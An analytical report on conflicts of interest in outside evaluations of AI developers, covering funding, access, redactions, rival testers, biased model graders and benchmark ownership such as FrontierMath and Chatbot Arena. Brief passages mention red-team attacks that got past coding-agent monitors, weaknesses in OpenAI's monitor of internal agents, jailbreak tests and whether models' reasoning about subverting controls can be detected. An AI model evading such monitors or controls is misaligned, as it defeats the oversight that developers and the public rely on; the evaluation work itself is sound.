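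Some delays in publication protect the public. If an evaluator finds a reliable way to make a model help with cyberattacks, publishing it before the developer can fix it would help attackers. AEF-1 therefore requires a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as reproducible flaws that could cause concrete harm soon and have a feasible technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A low score on an honesty test, for example, gives attackers nothing to exploit, so there is little reason to delay publishing it. The letter would allow only a time-limited process for redactions. A certifier should also insist on a deadline for delays, because a developer could use an open-ended delay to block publication.

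The developer also largely decides how long the evaluator stays and what it sees. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority at Anthropic that the company can't revoke at its discretion. Amodei's comparison with banking fails here because bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them.

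The evaluators do have the right to discuss the restrictions. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. METR and Apollo can say how redactions affected theirs. This gives a developer some reason to restrict less, since a refusal may look bad, but it doesn't give readers the missing evidence.

### One assessment, line by line

METR's assessment of Anthropic is an example of good disclosure, but also of how much such disclosure can leave unsettled. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot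 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings and the disclosures.

On payment, METR took none. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

AEF-1 includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer. METR correctly answered "No", but one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down the company's offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

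METR's conflict policy has a broader test than the checklist question. Under the policy, staff write down every potential conflict in full, along with what the people concerned contributed, and then ask whether a reasonable person with no ties to METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading it all. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman quotes the test with approval but doubts that the evaluators pass it.

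The colleague's review and the refusal of the job offer count for a lot in the assessment's favour, but a reviewer can check a calculation more easily than notice a question that nobody asked in an interview. The analysis also left plenty of room for judgement. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It isn't obvious which figure Anthropic would have preferred, because rapid progress can please investors and alarm regulators. A reasonable reader might trust the assessment slightly less because of the job talks, and would certainly want to know about them, but the checklist alone would not have revealed them.

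The redactions are a bigger problem. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

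Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR could still state its conclusion. But readers cannot check how METR reached it, and METR acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This makes the conflict check more important, because readers without the data cannot recalculate an estimate that may be biased.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, and it disclosed in its report that the check had been dropped. Every certificate should include such a disclosure when a developer narrows the scope after work has begun.

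### Borrowed equipment

The PAAI framework of November 2026 adds reliance on the developer's infrastructure to the ties worth checking. An evaluator that depends on the developer's credits or interface can lose the ability to test.

Suppose a laboratory plans to run D on 10,000 essays, using free credits from D's developer. D does badly on the first 4,000, and the developer declines to renew the credits. The laboratory can't finish the test it announced, even though nobody has altered a result or asked it to lie. If it publishes a partial result, the developer can call the work incomplete.

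The embedded evaluators all depend to some extent on the developer for equipment or computing. METR works on Anthropic's equipment and has used its tokens. OpenAI pays for the computing in Transluce's pilot and provides the devices and infrastructure on site. Anthropic wants evaluators that do not depend on it operationally, which is hard to reconcile with lending them the machines they work on. There may be no alternative when models and data are secret, because a developer will rarely let them leave its premises.

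A certifier can still reduce the risk by buying its own credits for any product on public sale, keeping its notes and analysis on its own machines where security allows, and getting a written promise of access until the agreed test is complete. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to buy a good deal. But a certifier can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

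### Former employers and present donors

Bak-Coleman's main complaint about AEF-1 is that its employment question covers only current employment. Someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting job for it last week or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "No". He gives two cases besides the job talks at Anthropic. In one, a researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show the earlier job. In the other, a researcher consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

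Both cases show that the question is too narrow, though neither shows that the work was biased. Scientific journals have long had a better question. *PNAS*, for instance, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could also cover a recent job, but an evaluator has to think to disclose it without being asked. METR disclosed the job talks unasked, which is how Bak-Coleman was able to criticise them.

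He also criticizes the donors. He argues that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. In his view, AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in the companies their money helps evaluate. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that assessed oil companies.

Transluce's accounts show that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it came as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves, so a check for payments from developers would have found nothing. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control, and it publishes these shares every year.

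A donor can influence an evaluator without asking for anything, because the evaluator knows it could lose the donor's money. The direction of the influence is less clear than Bak-Coleman's comparison suggests. Some people give to AI safety groups because they fear disaster, and they might welcome a harsh report about their own employer. That would also be a bias, and another reason to tell readers who the donors are and what they own.

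METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would struggle to meet that standard. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and concludes that it is not a meaningful check on Anthropic.

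### The case for evaluators with ties

METR explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. That is fair, but buyers still have a problem if developers present METR's work as the outside audit they promised in the White House accord.

The practical argument for allowing evaluators some ties to the industry is that very few people can do this work. Anthropic says evaluators need independence and expertise, including knowledge of how models can produce misleading test results. Many people with that expertise gained it at a developer or from people who had worked at one. A rule that excluded everyone with a past job, a friend or a donor in the industry might leave the evaluation to people who could not tell when a model or its developer was misleading them. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts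 where it can and disclose the rest.

Evaluators also need deep access to find problems that outsiders would miss, but working closely with a company creates ties to it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026 and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this. Publishing such findings shows that an evaluator is willing to embarrass its host to some degree, but outsiders can't know whether it held anything back.

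Bak-Coleman also expects the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold their shares. He answers that he is concerned with the structure and how it looks to the public, not with any individual's intentions. These details should still affect a certifier's decision, because someone who left a developer three years ago and sold every share has much less to gain than someone who still holds shares.

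Disclosure can close most of the gaps in the checklist without shrinking the pool of experts. A certifier can ask about jobs and consulting in the past four years, any job talks since the evaluation was first proposed, and large donors' stakes in the developer. It can also move anyone currently in job talks to other work until the report is out. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

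Future access is much harder to deal with, because a critical evaluator may not be invited back. METR noted in its Anthropic assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access to companies. The letter's protection against retaliation would help, but a developer can decline to renew an arrangement without giving a reason. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may well write its first report while negotiating the terms of the second. Signing a contract for both assessments before the first began would have removed that pressure.

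## When the certifier competes with or sells to those it measures

An evaluator that hopes for a second contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. Other business interests can make an evaluator too harsh, or draw its attention to one kind of fault at the expense of the rest. Three positions cause most of the trouble:

| Position of the tester | It gains if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | D scores low | The maker of Detector E tests D |
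| Supplier, customer or partner | D scores high | A company that installs D in schools tests D |
| Seller of a remedy | The test finds faults that its own product addresses | A company that sells a tool for spotting reworded essays tests D |

Suppose D catches 95% of unedited machine-written essays but only 60% of those that a student has reworded. The rival builds a test in which 80% of the essays are reworded, and D scores 67%. In the partner's test, 10% are reworded, and D scores 91.5%. The seller of the rewording tool reports only that D misses 40% of reworded essays. All three figures are correct, and each tester could defend its choice of essays.

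A reader who knows a tester's position can correct for it, at least roughly. The rival's 67% is probably too low for an ordinary school, and the partner's 91.5% may be too high. The 40% may be exactly right, but a school that receives few reworded essays has little reason to worry about it. It is much harder to correct for a firm's position when the firm holds several at once.

### Goodfire and its investor

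Goodfire, one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November 2026, has taken investment from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company, according to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025). Menlo led the round and had already backed Goodfire through a fund it runs with Anthropic. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic, and a Menlo partner joined Goodfire's board, so Goodfire is linked to Anthropic through its board as well as its shareholders.

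Bak-Coleman, who raised the case, leaves open whether Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, and notes that the public announcements do not show whether it has any control over the company. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the main investors in a later round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Anthropic is not on the list, but it could have kept its earlier shares without investing again.

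The direction of the bias is also unclear. Anthropic gains if an assessor embarrasses OpenAI, its rival, but as a shareholder in Goodfire it also gains if Goodfire keeps a valuable customer. If Anthropic held 1% of Goodfire (an invented figure), a sale of Goodfire to OpenAI for $5 billion would have brought Anthropic $50 million.

Goodfire sells a platform for examining and adjusting the insides of AI models, and it uses that platform in the assessment, according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes. Goodfire could benefit from finding faults, which would show that the platform works, or from pleasing OpenAI, which could bring more business. The two companies' takeover talks also covered a possible partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it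 could be more valuable on its own.

These interests point in different directions, but that does not mean they cancel out. The arrangement is still acceptable when the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who want to know about faults and can check Goodfire's findings themselves. It would not be acceptable for a public certificate, especially one that ranked OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

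### The gap for rivals in AEF-1

AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but no condition expressly bars a competitor from doing so. The evaluator does have to disclose any shares a competitor owns in it. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic, and Anthropic an evaluator of OpenAI, without either company breaking the rule on control. Similarly, the maker of E could own the laboratory that tests D.

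A certifier can close the gap in its contract by extending the ban on control to the developer's competitors. The 2026 standard for inspection bodies goes further by barring a Type A body from making competing products or belonging to a company that does.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines on treating heart disease, have a milder rule. Under their policy, a panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the guideline. A member with such a tie can join the discussion, so the panel keeps their knowledge, but they cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

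The cardiology rule works only where there is a panel, because a single firm that designs the test, runs it and writes the report has no vote to give up. To use the rule, a certifier would have to treat a firm like Goodfire as an expert witness. The firm would explain its findings to people with no such ties, who would then decide on the certificate, though a persuasive firm could still sway their vote.

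### Apollo Research and Watcher

Apollo Research evaluates AI models and also sells a remedy for some of the problems it looks for. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* presents Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Reports of problems with these agents help Apollo sell Watcher.

Apollo has also tested monitors made by AI developers. In July 2026 it published lessons from attacking Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead. In September it attacked a similar OpenAI system, Codex auto-review. It reports that it found vulnerabilities and is working with OpenAI to mitigate them. A company that trusts the monitor built into its coding agent has less need for Watcher, so Apollo was also partly competing with the developers whose monitors it tested.

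Apollo Research's current pilot at OpenAI raises the same issue. One of the pilot's four questions is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. If the answer is no, companies will want better monitors. The web page announcing the pilot carries a banner inviting readers to try Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product.

Apollo Research's published conflict policy is strict on several other points. Apollo takes no work where pay depends on the outcome, and it accepts only contract payments, not grants or investments, from organisations it evaluates. It removes anyone with a financial interest in the developer from the evaluation. None of these rules covers a product whose sales may depend on the findings, although Apollo says they are only part of its internal policy.

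A good argument in Apollo's defence is that people who believe agents are dangerous tend both to study the danger and to build protection against it, so its product may follow from the belief rather than the other way round. Many of its findings are also easy to check. If Apollo shows OpenAI an attack that gets past a monitor, OpenAI can rerun it. Bias is more likely to affect which faults Apollo looks for and how serious it judges them.

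Contracts can limit the temptation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with outside testers. The agreements let testers reuse their work for research and publication but not commercially. A similar term in the current pilot would stop Apollo from using OpenAI's results to advertise or improve Watcher. Apollo could also mention Watcher in every report on monitoring, so that readers know about the product.

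A nonprofit can also have an interest in alarming people about AI. Transluce, for example, is a nonprofit with a product called Docent for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. If its tools are as open and accessible as it says, it has less to gain from doing so.

### Accenture and Claude

Accenture, a consulting company, is both an evaluator and a business partner of Anthropic. In September 2026 it became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and its work includes attacking new models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. A damaging evaluation of Claude would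 make it harder for Accenture to sell that work.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience of how companies use AI in practice as an advantage. Faculty, a specialist AI business within Accenture, will lead the evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still undecided.

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could easily absorb the loss of Anthropic as a client, but the loss would hurt the managers whose careers depend on selling Claude. A buyer of Accenture's findings should therefore ask whether those managers have any say over Faculty's staff, pay or reports.

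As a customer, Accenture wants to know about faults in a tool its own programmers use, but it may not want its clients to read about them. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an assessor with a user's interest in the product is a second party, so Accenture's evaluation of Claude Code would not be third-party work. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would bar an evaluator with this much other business with the developer.

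The tie may also affect other developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe the deal as creating a full evaluation practice. If that practice later evaluates OpenAI's or Google's models, it will use capacity that their competitor helped build.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

A rival can produce useful findings under the right conditions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. The main results, published on 27 August, were mixed for both:

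| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | OpenAI | The Claude models did well, slightly better than o3 on some tests |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules | OpenAI | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | OpenAI | The Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and made more errors |
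| Behaviour in simulated high-stakes situations | Anthropic | o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 overall; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse |

A tester can make a rival's model look good or bad on the 70% figure by choosing what to count. A model that declines 70 of 100 questions can make at most 30 false statements, which looks good, but it can also give at most 30 correct answers, which looks bad. OpenAI could have published only the unflattering count, but it reported both sides and credited the Claude models with recognising their own uncertainty.

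The most persuasive results were those in which a company praised its competitor, such as Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4. Suppose the maker of model E tests a competitor's model D, which is equally likely to be better or worse than E. If D is worse, the maker of E reports "worse" 90% of the time. If D is better, the maker of E is biased enough to still report "worse" 60% of the time. A report of "worse" is then only 1.5 times as likely when it is true as when it is false (0.9/0.6), and raises the chance that D is worse from 50% to 60%. A report of "better" is 4 times as likely when it is true as when it is false (0.4/0.1), and raises the chance that D is better from 50% to 80%.

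It also helped that each company was both tester and target, so each knew that an unfair test could invite another in return. They shared initial results with each other before publication to catch misunderstandings, and both warned that the comparisons were not exact. Each had used its own tests while developing its models, which could have given those models an advantage. The exchange also widened the range of tests. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said that designing test scenarios involves so many choices that no single research team can explore them all.

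However, rivals' interests conflict only on some questions. OpenAI and Anthropic each want to look safer than the other, but both benefit if the public believes that leading AI models are safe. The exercise is therefore stronger evidence of which model did better on a test than of whether either was safe enough.

It also depended on goodwill. That same August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The companies later came close to another agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

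### A rival's model as the grader

An evaluator can unknowingly favor one competitor through its choice of grader. Many tests have no answer key, so evaluators use a language model to grade the answers or choose the better of two. The company that built the grader may also have built one of the models being tested, and grader models tend to score their own answers higher.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared language models used as graders with human judges. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their data too limited to prove a bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) identified a possible mechanism.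 Models could often tell their own summaries from those of others, and when the researchers trained them to do this better, their preference for their own work grew.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate quality from bias, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine graders with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers too highly, and also favoured other models from the same family. The second result matters more for certifiers, because it means they can't remove the bias by grading with a different model from the same company.

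*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models' preference for their own answers on mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Stronger models were more often right to prefer their own answers, but when their answers were wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer them. Having the grader reason at length before deciding reduced this bias. The paper tested older models, so a certifier should measure the bias of whichever grader it uses now.

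Even a small preference in a grader can produce a convincing false result. Suppose two models are equally good, but the grader picks the one from its own family 55% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, that model will win about 550. With an unbiased grader, it would be expected to win 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. The 50 extra wins are about three standard deviations, which looks like strong evidence that the model is better. More comparisons would make this false result look more certain, because they reduce random error but not the grader's bias.

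Wherever possible, the certifier can score responses against fixed answers instead of using a grader, or it can choose a grader whose maker has no model in the test. If every good grader comes from a company in the test, it can use one from each company and publish their scores separately. It should also have people grade a random sample. Hiding the models' names helps but is not enough, because a grader can recognise a model's style.

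### How antivirus makers and testers fell out

Makers of security software have been arguing about biased tests for much longer. In 2012 Imperva, which sold protection for databases and websites, tested more than 40 antivirus products on 82 new viruses and reported that they initially detected fewer than 5%. It advised companies to spend less on antivirus software and more on other defences, which could benefit its own business. Critics replied that Imperva had used VirusTotal, a website that runs files through basic versions of many products, and that VirusTotal itself warned against using it for such comparisons.

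Makers and testers of anti-malware software founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 to agree on fair methods. Its most serious dispute was with NSS Labs, an American testing company and AMTSO member. In February 2017 CrowdStrike, a security company, asked a court to stop NSS from publishing a test of its product, arguing that the test was incomplete. The judge refused, and NSS published a poor rating.

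The following year AMTSO adopted a standard under which testers tell makers about a test in advance and let them comment on it. NSS objected that makers could prepare for the test, and that makers outnumbered testers in AMTSO, which had written the rules. In September 2018 NSS sued AMTSO and three of its members, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who did not follow the standard. The US Justice Department told the court that the special legal protection for standards bodies depends partly on a balance of interests, and that the judge should not assume AMTSO qualified for it.

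The case ended without a ruling on whether there had been a boycott. In May 2019 NSS settled with CrowdStrike, withdrew the 2017 results and admitted it had not configured the product properly. A judge dismissed the complaint that August but let NSS revise it, and NSS dropped the case in December. NSS closed in October 2020, citing the pandemic.

CrowdStrike was right that the test was flawed, though it also gained from attacking it. NSS made a bad mistake, but its worry about makers setting the rules for those who test their products was justified. A certifier for AI should let the developer see how the evaluator has set up its system and report errors before publication, but the developer should have no vote on the method and no power to block the result.

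### Remedies and their costs

Divestment is the most complete remedy. Anthropic could sell any shares it still holds in Goodfire, and Apollo could sell Watcher to another company. But a young firm that turns away every investor with a stake in AI may not survive, and an evaluator left with only evaluations to sell depends more heavily on the companies it evaluates. Income from Watcher can support Apollo if developers stop hiring it.

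Recusal is less burdensome and works well when the interest belongs to one person. Apollo's policy already requires it. It removes one expert from the work, which hurts a team of six more than a large firm. Recusal doesn't help when the interest belongs to the firm itself, because it owns the product or has the rival as a shareholder.

A large company can instead put its evaluators in a separate division, as Accenture could with Faculty. This keeps scarce experts available, but both divisions still have the same owners and, at the top, the same managers. The separation is a weak safeguard unless the company also sets evaluators' pay without regard to other sales, keeps sales staff away from reports, and lets an outsider check that it does both.

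Auditors of company accounts face a firmer rule. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in one year. Enron's collapse helped to bring about the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain services, such as keeping their books or designing their financial systems. Auditors can still sell such services to companies they do not audit.

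The rule is also meant to stop auditors from checking their own work. Apollo helped with Codex auto-review, so if it later assesses whether that monitor is adequate, it will partly be judging its own advice. Under a similar rule for AI, Apollo would report the vulnerabilities and leave the repairs to OpenAI or another firm. Repairs might then take longer, because the people who found a flaw often understand it best.

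Copying the ban on advice would not be enough for a case like Accenture's, where the main ties are buying Claude and helping others use it. Separate US securities rules let an auditor be an ordinary customer of its client but forbid most other direct business relationships. Under similar rules, Accenture could keep using Claude Code but would have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and running a joint business with it. This would leave fewer evaluators to choose from, since many firms large enough to do the work also sell AI to their clients.

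When rivals test their products jointly, the experts stay involved but have opposing interests. The makers of D and E could each choose 500 essays, under rules that both accept. If D beats E by 95% to 85% on the essays D's maker chose and loses by 83% to 93% on the essays E's maker chose, both average 89%, and neither maker has gained from its choices. The results for each half should also be published separately, because buyers can use the difference to see which product suits which essays.

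D's and E's makers could agree on a test that is easy for both, or one that suits their products and handicaps a new competitor. Regulators may also suspect them of collusion, which is what NSS accused the antivirus makers of. An outsider with no product should therefore set the test's difficulty and passing score, and any other detector maker should be able to enter on the same terms.

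## Who owns and pays for the benchmark

A benchmark is a test on which many developers report scores so that readers can compare their systems. Even an honest evaluator with no product of its own and no ties to developers can give a developer an undeserved win if that developer owns the questions, sees them early or decides which scores are published.

Suppose an impartial laboratory tests Detectors D and E on 1,000 machine-written essays. D's developer paid for the essays and kept copies of 800 of them. Both detectors catch 90% of essays they weren't tuned on, but D's engineers have tuned it on the 800 until it catches 99% of those. D therefore scores 97.2% on the test, and E scores 90%. The laboratory has done nothing wrong, and a check of its shareholders, staff and contracts with D's developer might find no conflict of interest.

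### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. The hardest problems would take a specialist several days, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of the full set. Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training, and many people assumed that no developer had them.

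According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It can see the problems and solutions for all but a held-out set of 50, for which it gets only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI could therefore rank models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a test that, of the three companies, only OpenAI could study.

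Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November launch and got it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, by which time Fortune (2025) was describing "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI could have told them that much under the contract, and has admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

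Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The Decoder reported that a verbal agreement forbade it, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development. But outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and a ban on training would still let a developer try ten versions of a model on the problems and release the one with the highest score. That would inflate the result.

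The held-out set was meant to reveal any advantage OpenAI had gained from seeing the solutions. It wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its 25%, and Epoch AI was still finalising it in January. It also has only 50 problems, so the score of a model that solves 25% overall would have a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. If such a model scored 10% on the held-out problems, readers would have good reason to be suspicious, but a score of 20% would be almost no evidence either way. And since OpenAI can read the held-out problems, it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

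### Two scores for o3

Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3. The model solved about 10% of the problems.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had given one reason for the company's higher figure in advance. He said that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it had a lot of computing power for each question. BusinessGhana quotes Chen and adds that the version OpenAI released used less computing power. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives two more possible reasons. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, and it tested the model on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

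The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch AI's 290, o3 could have repeated those 45 answers, failed every other problem and still scored 15.5%. More computing power is a more likely explanation, and using it isn't dishonest. But people who started using o3 in April got the model that solved 10% and could not use the system that produced the December figure.

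### What Epoch AI changed

The web page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work. When xAI paid it to test the model Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and the free computing credits, signed no non-disclosure agreement, and published a score of 2% on the hardest problems.

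Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes its newer benchmark, which goes further. Schmidt Sciences funded it with a grant, and when it launched nobody had solved any of its problems, so no answers existed for a sponsor to see. Computer programs check the proposed solutions. Epoch AI charges for access to these programs but promises to grant it uniformly and never exclusively. The method only works for questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. It would not work for testing D, because the evaluator has to know in advance who wrote each essay.

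The original benchmark also contained many errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026)). Secrecy probably helped the errors survive, since few outsiders could look for them. It also makes corrections hard to check. In January 2026 Epoch AI had found faults affecting two of the hardest problems, and the only models it then credited with solving them were OpenAI's. Epoch AI named the models and gave its reasons, but readers who can't see the problems have to trust a correction that benefits the sponsor.

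### Scores that changed on launch day

A developer can choose which scores its customers see first even if it doesn't own the benchmark. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 compared the model with others, and several figures changed over the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page.

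On the hardest FrontierMath problems, Astra stayed at 97.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. That part of the benchmark has 41 private problems, so Astra got 40 right each time, and Fable got 36, then 32, then 34. Astra's lead grew from four problems to eight, then shrank to six.

OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Carelessness is a plausible explanation, because two Anthropic models benefited from changes to their scores on a healthcare test. Readers could also check the FrontierMath figures against Epoch AI's own, but they had no similar way to check OpenAI's internal test of how often its models make things up. Astra's error rate on that test was 4.2% in the first version, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again the next day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that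 OpenAI's technical report on the model didn't say how many questions the test had.

A certifier should take competitors' scores from whoever runs the benchmark, with the date and version, and never from a developer's launch page. It should also keep a public log of its corrections, with reasons, as Epoch AI does.

### Chatbot Arena and its private tests

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model i has a strength πᵢ and its chance of beating model j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 10 points ahead should win about 51%.

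Visitors write the questions, so no developer can buy them in advance. But the organisers decide which models appear, how often they appear, and which scores are published. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined those decisions in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million contests covering 243 models from 42 developers.

They found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Academic laboratories had none. The researchers identified the private models by asking them who had made them, which they admit is only approximate, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the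 count. (LMArena is the company that grew out of the project, and now calls itself Arena.)

The two sides disagreed about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

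LMArena's figure for the effect of luck is about right. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points. A gain of 50 points would require real differences in how much visitors like the versions.

The scores of two versions of one model can differ by that much or nearly that much. The researchers, several of whom work for the developer Cohere, entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The margins of error overlap, as LMArena pointed out, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

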